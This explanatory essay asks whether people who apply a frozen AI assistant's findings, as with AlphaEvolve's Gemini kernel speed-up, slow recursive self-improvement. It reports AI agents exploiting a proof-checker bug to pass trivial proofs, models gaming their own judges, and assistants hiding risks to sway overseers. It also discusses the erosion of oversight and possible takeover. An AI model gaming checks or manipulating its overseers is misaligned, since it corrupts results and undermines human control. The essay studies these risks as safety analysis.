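# When People Apply AI Research Findings to Train the Next Model: Does a Human Step Slow Recursive Improvement?

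## How a finding by a frozen assistant reaches the next model

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every person at intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as they kept it under control.

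AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next model. Some proposals would forbid AI from improving AI but let it help with safety research, only if it is a frozen assistant. A frozen assistant cannot train any model, and its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) stay fixed while people use it. Suppose it finds a faster way to do a calculation that training depends on, and an engineer uses the finding to build the successor, the next model the company trains. The successor is then cheaper or better, even though the assistant has not changed or trained anything.

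The engineer's part in this may slow the process down, make it safer, or only change who starts the training run. Its effects on speed and safety can differ. A careful check might take very little time, and a long delay might not help people judge what they are applying any better.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, consists of many billions of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers.

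Training sets a model's weights. A training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the real continuation, calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with new batches, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Later phases often use scores instead of text. The model attempts a task, a grader awards a reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely.

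Inference is the use of the finished model. The arithmetic is the same, but the computer reads the weights without changing them. A user who corrects a chatbot may then get a better answer, because the correction is now part of the text the model is working from. The weights haven't changed, so the next user gets the same model.

Freezing a model rules out learning that lasts in the weights, but the model can still reason at length, run code, keep notes in files and read the notes of other copies of itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish refining answers with frozen weights from "test-time training", which updates the weights during use, and from a separate training phase. They also describe improvements to the harness, the software around a model: its instructions, tools, memory stores and stopping rules. An agent can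 edit its own harness, and those edits can accumulate indefinitely while the weights stay fixed, so a frozen assistant may perform better after six months.

The other half of the definition is that the assistant cannot train any model, even a small one for an experiment. Much research on machine learning consists of training small models to see whether an idea works before trying it on a large one. A frozen assistant can design such an experiment and write the code, but a person has to run it.

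### The route from finding to successor

A finding passes through five stages on its way into a new model.

1. The assistant proposes something: an idea, a proof, an experimental design, a piece of code.
2. A person reads the proposal and decides whether it is worth using. Most proposals go no further.
3. A person implements it, which may mean months of engineering or a single approved change to the company's code.
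4. A training run produces a successor with new weights.
5. The developer freezes the successor and puts it to work as the next assistant.

Weights change only in the fourth stage. The second and third stages make up the human step, but the outline doesn't specify how much thought goes into it. An engineer may spend weeks testing a proposal or approve it without reading it. The process becomes recursive only at the fifth stage, and only if the successor is a better source of findings than the assistant it replaces or the savings let the developer reach the next successor sooner.

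### A worked case: AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google has publicly taken a finding along most of this route. In May 2025 its AI laboratory announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to search for better computer programs. According to the technical paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that can be changed, and writes an evaluation function, which is code that automatically scores any version of the program. Two Gemini models then read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The system runs and scores each edited program, then stores the result in a database that it draws on for the next round of proposals.

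None of this changes Gemini's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a mathematical paper that reports a search built on the same pattern, describes AlphaEvolve's discovery process as happening entirely at inference time and contrasts it with methods that adapt a model's weights to the problem. Whether AlphaEvolve also meets the second half of the definition depends on the job. Its evaluation function can involve training a small machine-learning model, and in such a job the system would be more than a frozen assistant. In the job relevant here, the function only timed code.

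The code was a kernel, a small program written to run one operation as fast as possible on a particular chip. This one multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large to process at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. Its speed depends on whether the tile sizes keep the chip calculating instead of waiting for data. The best size varies with the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the compiler. Engineers had either run a new search whenever the shapes changed or written rules of thumb by hand, which was slow and required deep knowledge of the hardware.

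AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better tiling rule. The team collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, used half the shapes in the search, and held back the rest to test whether a winning rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The score was the kernel's measured running time on Google's own AI chips. A tiling rule changes how the work is divided, not the mathematics, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but could not make its answers wrong. Google put the winning rule into production and has used it to train Gemini.

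Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23% faster on average than it had with the rule that experts had designed, and that Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. The second figure is smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had originally taken up only about a twentieth of the total. This estimate is rough because the 23% is an average, but it shows why a large gain on one component can be a small gain for the successor.

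The automation also saved engineers' time. According to the paper, optimising such a kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier figure as "weeks". On either figure, this may matter more to the pace of research than the 1% saving, because it frees the engineers for other work.

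The kernel's speed-up came from the tiling rule, which is a separate discovery from AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind was 56 years old and needed 49.

People were involved at every step. They chose the kernel, decided to minimise its running time, and put the result into use. The paper's acknowledgements for the kernel work list one person as leading it, one as contributing significantly, two as advising and five as reviewing. Some findings needed closer checking than others. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a chip's circuit design, the chip's designers checked that the new version was correct. When it sped up another kernel by editing compiler-generated code, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The tiling rule needed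 less checking because it could not make the answers wrong.

The rule reduced the computing time needed for the same training. This did not directly make Gemini more capable, but a developer can use the time saved to train more or finish earlier. A stronger Gemini could plausibly improve AlphaEvolve in turn, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked less well when it used only a small model. In 2025 they described the gains from this feedback as moderate and said each cycle took on the order of months.

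### How much a person has to add

The tiling rule arrived as finished code. Other findings leave people much more or much less to do, so a rule about the human step will affect each finding differently.

A general insight leaves people the most to do. Suppose an assistant works out that a model's mistakes with long documents come mainly from one kind of training text. Somebody still has to decide whether to remove that text, rewrite it or outweigh it with other data, then test the remedy on a small scale and find out whether it also works on a large one. Two companies could apply the same insight quite differently.

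A specified method leaves less. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* gives the example of DiscoPOP, a procedure for training models towards preferred answers, which came out of work by the Japanese company Sakana AI and which a language model wrote. The recipe is complete, but engineers must fit it to their own systems, and it may not survive the move. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay, describes AI agents that worked on an open problem in safety research, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. They did far better than two human researchers had, yet the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production. (Agents that run their own training experiments are not frozen assistants, but a frozen one could hand over a method of the same kind.)

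When the finding is finished code, a person may only need to test and approve it. AlphaEvolve found a seven-line rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. An engineer can read the rule in a minute, though understanding why it works takes longer. Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it to all its data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

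Training data and reward scores are the borderline case. The assistant writes the examples the successor learns from, or grades the successor's attempts during training, so its output enters the weights almost directly. Novikov and colleagues suggest something close to this as a natural next step for AlphaEvolve. They would distill what Gemini achieves with the help of the long search into the next generation of base models, so that the next Gemini starts closer to that level.

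An assistant that supplies training data can still technically meet the definition of frozen, because its own weights stay fixed and a person starts the run. But that person has chosen a source of data without reading what it contains. At a minute each, a million examples would take one reader more than eight years of full-time work. Supplying reward scores is even harder to fit under the definition, because the training program requests them continually as it runs and adjusts the new model's weights in response, so nobody can review each score before it takes effect. An assistant in that position does not start the training but helps carry it out, and it is doubtful whether "no power to train any model" still describes it.

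This is ordinary practice. Chen and colleagues sort self-improvement methods by who or what validates each change. In "human in the loop" methods, a person reviews each change. In "human on the loop" methods, an automatic signal validates changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In "closed loop" methods, the system does everything itself. Nearly all the work they surveyed has a human on the loop. They add that outsiders can see leading companies' internal practice only to the extent that the companies publish it.

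### The broad and strict senses of recursive self-improvement

Whether the AlphaEvolve case counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In the broad sense, the term covers any process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more, whether or not people take part. Turing Post uses it this way, and notes that people still set the goals and validate the results in most present work. In the strict sense, the term covers only processes that don't need people. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that AI had not reached that point.

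AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense but falls well short of the strict one. The same is true of every human-applied finding, meaning one that reaches a successor only because a person chose to use it in training. A rule that only people may apply findings would therefore prevent strict recursive self-improvement by definition but still allow the broad kind. People who accept this still disagree about which sense matters.

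No sharp line separates the two senses of recursion. A contributor to the online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code, and asks how far out of the loop people must be before the term fully applies. A single pass along the route is not recursion in either sense. In October 2026 the company Recursive released Flint, its first public model. The company said that its AI research system, the Eureka Machine, had contributed to Flint's architecture, its training recipes and the kernels that run it. Using Flint to improve the Eureka Machine was still a goal.

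## The case that a human step is a real brake

People who see the human step as a real brake mostly fear recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where the process needs no people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because "AI operates just much, much more quickly than the humans do". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related argument that weaker loops that include people are arguably running already, but full autonomy could bring the most dramatic growth, possibly faster than exponential. On this view, a person who has to approve each finding holds the process to something like human speed.

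The full position consists of four claims. People take time, which lengthens the research cycle (the time from one model's arrival to its successor's). People discard findings that are wrong or dangerous. People can stop the process, because nothing reaches a successor unless somebody puts it there. And somebody remains answerable for what the successor does. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, an engineer who approves every finding after a quick skim discards none of them, but still takes some time and may lose their job over the result.

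### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, give a detailed plan for keeping people in the process. They want developers to stop aiming for AI that does research alone and instead build AI that is good at doing research with people, an approach they call co-improvement.

Weston and Foerster would treat research collaboration as a skill to train, much as companies have trained models to code. Developers would first write benchmarks that measure how well a model helps a researcher choose a problem, build a test for it, propose methods, design and run experiments, and work out why something failed. They would then collect training data and develop methods to raise those scores. People and AI would also work out the AI's values together and test them in the same way. Weston and Foerster care more about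 the quality of the research than the quantity, and contrast their aim with "AI scientist" systems that produce whole papers automatically. Foerster is a co-author of one of those systems.

They expect this to be faster than self-improvement because AI cannot yet do the whole job and is good at different things from people. Past leaps in AI often paired new data with a new method, as when AlexNet, a neural network, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers found each pairing only after much effort and many dead ends, so a model that makes them better at searching should bring the next one sooner.

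The safety argument is that an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard for what people need. If people take part in each step, they have more chances to notice this and change direction. Weston and Foerster also hope that people and AI working together could produce AI with a superhuman grasp of machine-learning theory, which could then help make AI provably safe.

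If Weston and Foerster are right, taking people out now would slow research down, so their defence of the human step gives up the claim that it causes delay. Their argument also holds only while AI is too immature to improve itself, and they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once AI does better research alone, the faster path may no longer be the safer one, and a company would have to choose between them. Weston and Foerster even expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain a necessary part of decisions after that, but don't explain what would keep people necessary. Their position paper offers no experiment comparing co-improvement with self-improvement.

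### Whether research could go on without people

In the TechCrunch article *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board, distinguishes using AI in research from handing research over to it. She describes companies as using AI for as much as they can, which she thinks is different from the classic definition of recursive self-improvement, "that there are no humans needed". She compares this to programming, which moved from machine code to assembly language and then to compiled languages, each further from the workings of the computer, while a person was still "in some intuitive sense, running the show". By Toner's distinction, a frozen assistant whose findings people apply is like a compiler, because people are still in charge of the work.

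Toner does not find this reassuring. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes her remark to TIME that the attempt to automate AI research fully deserves a "what the fuck" reaction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report from a CSET workshop she led in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, describes two ways that people could remain central. AI might speed up only some tasks, so that the tasks left to people set the overall pace. Or progress might keep requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, and research could then move very fast with people still at its centre.

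The report also describes a path in which AI takes over one task after another until research runs a thousand times faster and human involvement falls towards zero. The participants did not agree on which path was likely, but Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI does more, because people would be able to follow less of the research and, with competition, would have less time to review it.

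Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, has turned Toner's line into a set of milestones. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she measures automation in any field by asking how much output would fall if all the people disappeared.

- Adequacy is the first point at which the loss is less than 100%. Machines can make some progress alone, however slow and poor. Farming has not reached it: tractors raise yields enormously, but without people they would stand idle.
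- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would speed progress up. Chess is already there, since a person who teams up with a strong chess program adds only cost.

Adequacy matters most to the idea of a brake. Until AI reaches it, AI research would stop if people all stopped work, so they hold a veto that doesn't depend on any law. Cotra thought that AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been "totally shocked" if they had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within one more. People could also lose their veto without noticing. Cotra thinks they will struggle to tell when AI first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its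 research to AIs that could barely manage it.

A rule that keeps assistants frozen would preserve the veto artificially. However capable the assistants became, they could not start a training run, so no successor would appear without people. After supremacy, the rule would be expensive to keep, and a company with competitors would have a strong incentive to reduce the human step to approval without real judgement.

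Cotra described the same pressure in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If people check everything the AIs produce, they slow progress. If they rely on the output without good grounds, they give the AIs the power to take over. She hopes for techniques that would justify relying on AI's work with less checking. Without them, a company that spends less time checking will also catch fewer dangers.

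### Automated research and self-rewriting

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues that people use the term too broadly. He recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is thinking with, "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Such an AI might realise that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings. A model that automates AI research works roughly as human researchers do, selecting data, adjusting settings, improving training tasks and checking whether the scores go up.

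Lermen thinks an AI that rewrote its own thinking as it ran would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, a rapid jump to AI far beyond human ability. He is less sure about automated research, because feedback is slower and the AI doesn't understand what it is changing. This contrast supports the case for a human step, because ordinary research, unlike self-rewriting, leaves code, data and experimental results outside the model, where a person can inspect them, and needs a training run that a person can refuse to start.

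Lermen himself still expects rapid progress and, by default, the loss of human control. He argues that a self-rewriting AI would probably understand how its preferences were stored and might be able to pass them on intact. But an AI doing ordinary research has as much difficulty as people do in controlling its successor's goals, so the goals could drift further with each generation. The work could also go wrong if a new model learned to cheat on training tasks that a less capable predecessor had designed.

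The risk of derailment is a reason to have a person discard bad findings. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that models which reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. A person who notices that a score rose for the wrong reason provides a correction that the loop lacks. But they also report that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, so it is uncertain how often a person would notice.

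In the 2026 talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that oversight breaks down as automated research grows, and that automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He also doubts that people will stay involved for long. A preprint by Lermen (2026) cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

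### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects recursive improvement to slow itself down. In his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he lists what a runaway process would require: models must keep producing better models, each improvement must be bigger than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he thinks friction breaks all three assumptions. He names three sources of friction.

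One argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error does not reliably make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later phases of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging the model elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of techniques for finding model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

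Extra agents also add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar things, and people have to direct them. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

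The last is money and politics. Company leaders decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert doubts they would let AI models use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised. He considers this a small but permanent friction.

These lead him to predict that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He expects AI to automate engineering first and then routine model research, with a real gain from each. He sees no equally simple step after that, because further progress would need either thousands of well-coordinated agents or discoveries on the scale of a new paradigm. He warns that an S-shaped curve feels like an exponential near the bottom, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step.

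Later evidence counts somewhat against the view that progress is linear. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. However, a single doubling of the rate does not establish exponential growth, and benchmark scores are the kind of measure Lambert expected AI to be good at raising.

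Lambert's argument gives limited support to a mandatory human step, since only some of the friction comes from people. Automated research would still be narrow if nobody supervised it. If he is right about that narrowness, progress stays roughly linear whether or not a human step is required. Otherwise, human attention becomes one of the main remaining limits on progress, and companies will want to remove that limit.

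### Worley's moratorium and its concession

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Worley borrows two terms from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating systems. An open-loop system carries out its plan whatever happens, while a closed-loop system adjusts to the results of its actions. Worley argues that open-loop AI is less dangerous because somebody else has to improve it, which gives that person a chance to apply judgement. He compares a nuclear "dead hand", which launches missiles automatically, with a system in which a person makes the final decision.

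Worley would place a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. He guesses that this "perhaps makes us 20% safer". When a commenter objected that the safety came mainly from severely limiting the AI's capabilities, Worley agreed that most AI safety policies work that way and said governments might choose it deliberately. Another commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how far and how fast these controllers can change anything, which is an alternative to requiring a person's approval.

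Worley himself raises the most serious objection, which is that people will keep improving open-loop AIs. He grants that an AI and the people who improve it together form a closed loop, and that the AI may still turn out to be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about recursive improvement, which can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. A rule that requires "a human in the loop" is therefore too vague unless it specifies what the person does and at what point.

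The concession most weakens the claim that people discard bad findings. An engineer who keeps what raises a model's scores and drops what doesn't supplies the feedback that recursive improvement needs, and the better the engineer's judgement, the faster the models improve. Discarding dangerous findings can still slow improvement, provided people can recognise the danger and are willing to give up the gain.

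The argument that people take time holds only in a weaker form. A slower loop still compounds, so the delay postpones each successor without preventing it. Weston and Foerster would deny that there is currently any delay. The argument that people are answerable for what they do still holds, because it never depended on the loop being open. But answerability doesn't slow the loop, and it makes the loop safer only if the prospect of blame leads people to check more carefully.

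Of the ways a human step could slow recursive improvement, the power to stop holds up best. If every pass through the loop needs a person to start a training run, people can end the loop by declining, however good the AI assistants have become. But an engineer who refuses to start a run at one company can't stop runs at the others. Clark describes a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

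## The case that it only changes who starts the training run

Worley's concession, that an AI and the people who improve it together form a closed loop, opens the way to a stronger claim. A person who applies a frozen assistant's findings may change nothing except who starts the training run. The claim has three premises:

1. How good a successor is depends on what its developers know about building models and on whether somebody uses that knowledge. It makes no difference who uses it.
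2. People whose companies compete will use any finding that works.
3. An AI system with the power to train its own successor would use the same findings.

If all three are true, the successor is the same in both cases, and the whole process behaves as if the AI had started the training run itself.

A finding should work equally well no matter who applies it. Google's tiling rule would have cut Gemini's training time by the same 1% if a program had installed it without human approval. The argument depends mainly on its premise about competition, because people are free to refuse a finding and the argument holds only if they don't. The comparison with an AI that trains its own successor matters mostly for safety, since such an AI might make changes that no developer would want.

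### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

The most detailed case for not focusing on who acts is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by a single AI agent that rewrites itself. He thought automating ordinary research and development was a more direct route to one.

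He assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up every human task. Any part of AI research that machines can't yet do is a human task, so he concludes that these advances will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research too.

AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for model designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything or modify itself. One tool may improve a training method while another improves a chip, and whoever builds the next tools can use both improvements. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together do any task on request, including developing new services. The technology improves recursively without any single part of the process improving itself.

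These services could all be frozen, so that they don't learn while in use. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories. Other people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence and could still use the scientist's solutions. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance. Each released version of an AI system can stay fixed while a separate process builds the next one from the experience of many copies.

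He didn't assume that people would leave the process. At the time, people had to define what an automated search would cover, and he expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But automating even narrow searches would let researchers test those ideas much faster. He expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, and each hour of their work to produce more and more progress, with no obvious limit.

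In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes "human-mediated feedback" that is developing into recursive improvement of the whole system. For example, researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, how changing the weights would affect the error. Software took over this calculus, which opened the field to many more people and helped start the deep-learning boom. He expects removing any single bottleneck to bring only a modest gain, but removing all of them to bring a revolution.

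### Why Drexler thought this route was safer

Drexler drew a hopeful conclusion from this account, though someone who fears recursive improvement could conclude that a human step leaves the danger in place. He thought the danger lay mainly in opaque agents that modify themselves, and recursive improvement doesn't need them. Developers can test fixed components separately before using them, and can limit the information, memory and computing power each one gets. They can also have independent systems check one another's work for faults.

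A person's approval of each finding plays little part in Drexler's account. He distinguishes three roles for people: participating, where they act inside the research loop and may delay it; guiding, where they set objectives and assess results; and monitoring, where they watch for danger and step in if necessary. People can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so he thought research on basic methods could run very fast while they still did both. A new training algorithm has no effect on the outside world until somebody builds an application with it, and he expected people to be much more involved at that point.

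Basic research and applications are less separate now than Drexler's argument requires. A better way to train Gemini or Claude improves a general-purpose model, which the company sells to the public and also uses for its own research. Drexler's own later essay describes language models as filling human-like roles, including proposing solutions and reviewing results. If copies of one model do both jobs, the reviewer may share the proposer's blind spots.

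Even in 2019 he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Good AI development services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thought people probably would build them unless somebody prevented it. His account therefore strongly supports the premise that recursive improvement doesn't depend on who acts, but only conditionally supports the view that this is nothing to worry about.

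### What the "self" in self-improvement refers to

In *From AGI to ASI*, researchers at Google DeepMind write that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and that they would be equally happy to call it "recursive auto-improvement". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses the term broadly, to cover gains that soon fizzle out as well as gains that explode.

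However, this only settles what to call the process, and two loops with the same structure can run at very different speeds. Ord shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, requires the time for each loop to shrink towards zero. A human step that always took a week would rule that out, but growth could still be exponential or faster.

The structural reading better shows where a human step would and would not apply. The DeepMind researchers describe three mechanisms of recursive improvement and compare them to processes in human evolution.

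- **Code and designs.** AI systems write better architectures, training algorithms or chip designs for their successors. The researchers compare these to genes, because they determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power.
- **Data.** AI systems produce proofs, software tools, notes and worked answers that save effort later, as human culture does. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero improved in this way with a fixed design. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would have picked, trained the network on the results, and then began the next search from a better starting point.
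- **Many agents together.** Agents specialise, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. The human comparison is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. The researchers think most gains from groups of agents today come from working in parallel, and they are unsure how much specialisation will matter.

An engineer can read a change to the code before it takes effect, but this is much harder with changes to the training data. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that, at the launch of GPT-5, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said it "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which one model helps to generate the data that trains the next.

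Without a training run, an assistant whose weights are frozen can leave notes and tools for later copies, and a group of agents can reorganise its work. A rule about who may start a training run would not affect either.

### Introspective and extrospective improvement

People who discuss AI safety on online forums sometimes distinguish introspective improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own thinking as it works, from extrospective improvement, in which it does ordinary research that benefits a different system. Anything a frozen assistant contributes to a successor is extrospective.

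Ordinary research leaves code and results that people can inspect, whoever starts the training run. So part of the safety that people attribute to the human step may come from the way the research works, and would remain if an AI started the run, as long as somebody still looked at the records.

Others think the difference is one of degree. In the discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, one contributor contrasts an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and build another model, with a "hard" form, in which an AI redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals. Another asks how a new version of a system differs from a successor, and a third describes a continuum. In an intermediate case, a frozen assistant might study a copy of its own weights and recommend particular edits, which an engineer then makes.

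### Whether competition makes people use what works

A company that turns down a cheaper way to train its models pays more than a rival that accepts it. It is hard to see why anyone would refuse a finding like the tiling rule, which saves money and can't make the answers wrong. The DeepMind researchers list deliberate slowdown among the things that might hold AI back, but they think economic and political pressure could override it.

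Drexler argues that competition puts less pressure on people to hand large decisions to machines. In missile defence and high-speed trading, whoever reacts fastest has the advantage, so people have a strong reason to let machines act. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and mistakes in them are more serious. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he writes, and people can choose among those options without falling behind. For that reason, he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

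This shows that competition need not take the final decision away from people, but not that their decisions will change much. Drexler adds that a leader who is short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". If an AI wrote the menu and every option on it speeds up research, the leader keeps the authority to decide but has little influence over the pace.

The premise is weaker when a finding's value is uncertain or the finding conflicts with others, a difficulty Nathan Lambert of Interconnects stresses. A company that wants to use everything that works still has to find out which findings work together, and competition doesn't provide that information.

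### Whether an AI would use the same findings

An AI that could train its successor would presumably adopt a faster kernel as readily as an engineer would. But it might also make changes that serve its own goals. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single AI with bad goals corrupt all the AIs that come after it. A frozen assistant with the same goals would have to get a person to make the change, and the person might notice.

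The protection depends partly on how developers train the assistant. Drexler discusses this for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. He points out that an oracle also affects the world, through the people who follow its advice, although some people have thought oracles safer than agents that act for themselves.

If developers reward an assistant for the improvement its advice brings about, ignored advice earns nothing. The assistant's expected reward is the probability that people follow its advice multiplied by the improvement if they do. It can raise that reward by giving better advice or by making the advice more persuasive, even if that means hiding the risks. Drexler proposes scoring only the improvement the advice would bring if people followed it, so that the assistant gains nothing from persuasion. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing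 rather than good.

Even if a human step did not slow recursive improvement, it could still make it safer. The step's value for safety would depend on whether training rewarded the assistant for getting past the person.

### The reply that people select and direct

The best reply to this argument is that people may do much more than start the run. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to an AI system. Someone who only applies changes does little more than start the run, but someone who also evaluates and selects them is part of the improver, and replacing that person with an AI could lead to a different successor.

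The human step could also change how the process develops. Liu and colleagues stress that a more capable AI is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. For that, the improver itself has to get better. If people select the findings, that part of the improver doesn't automatically get better when a new model arrives, as it might if the model selected them. The same engineers still judge the findings, though they can get better tools.

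*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives examples of the tasks people do: deciding which of AlphaEvolve's algorithms to deploy, validating chip designs from an AI system called AlphaChip, and reviewing papers by automated researchers. These tasks could involve a great deal of judgement or almost none.

People matter most when an automatic score is wrong. The DeepMind researchers describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. A person who read the results might have rejected them, but an AI system that applied whatever passed the checker would have accepted them.

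The same experiment also counts against the reply, because other agents noticed the cheating. Several pointed it out to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but developers could give agents that power. Rejecting bad findings may therefore be necessary, but it may not require a human.

The choice of research direction supports the reply better. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the safety project in which Anthropic's agents designed every experiment. Anthropic describes this as the only meaningful human role in the project. An AI that chose its own problems might have worked on something else.

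The human role in directing research may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher's choice could have been better, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. They also concern only the next step in a project, which is a smaller decision than whether to start it.

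Anthropic expects progress to compound even if people keep control of the direction, because each person will be able to steer far more work. If so, the next model would differ from one an AI would have built alone, but it might not arrive much later.

### What would show which side is right

A company could find out how much its engineers contribute by recording where their choices differ from the AI's. Before the engineers saw a batch of findings, the AI would list the ones it would apply to the next model. Suppose it chose 40 out of 100. If the engineers applied 39 of those and nothing else, they would have done little more than start the training run. If they applied 15 of the 40 and ten that the AI had left out, they would have built a different model from the one it proposed. The total number of findings they rejected would be misleading, because the AI would have rejected 60 without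 them.

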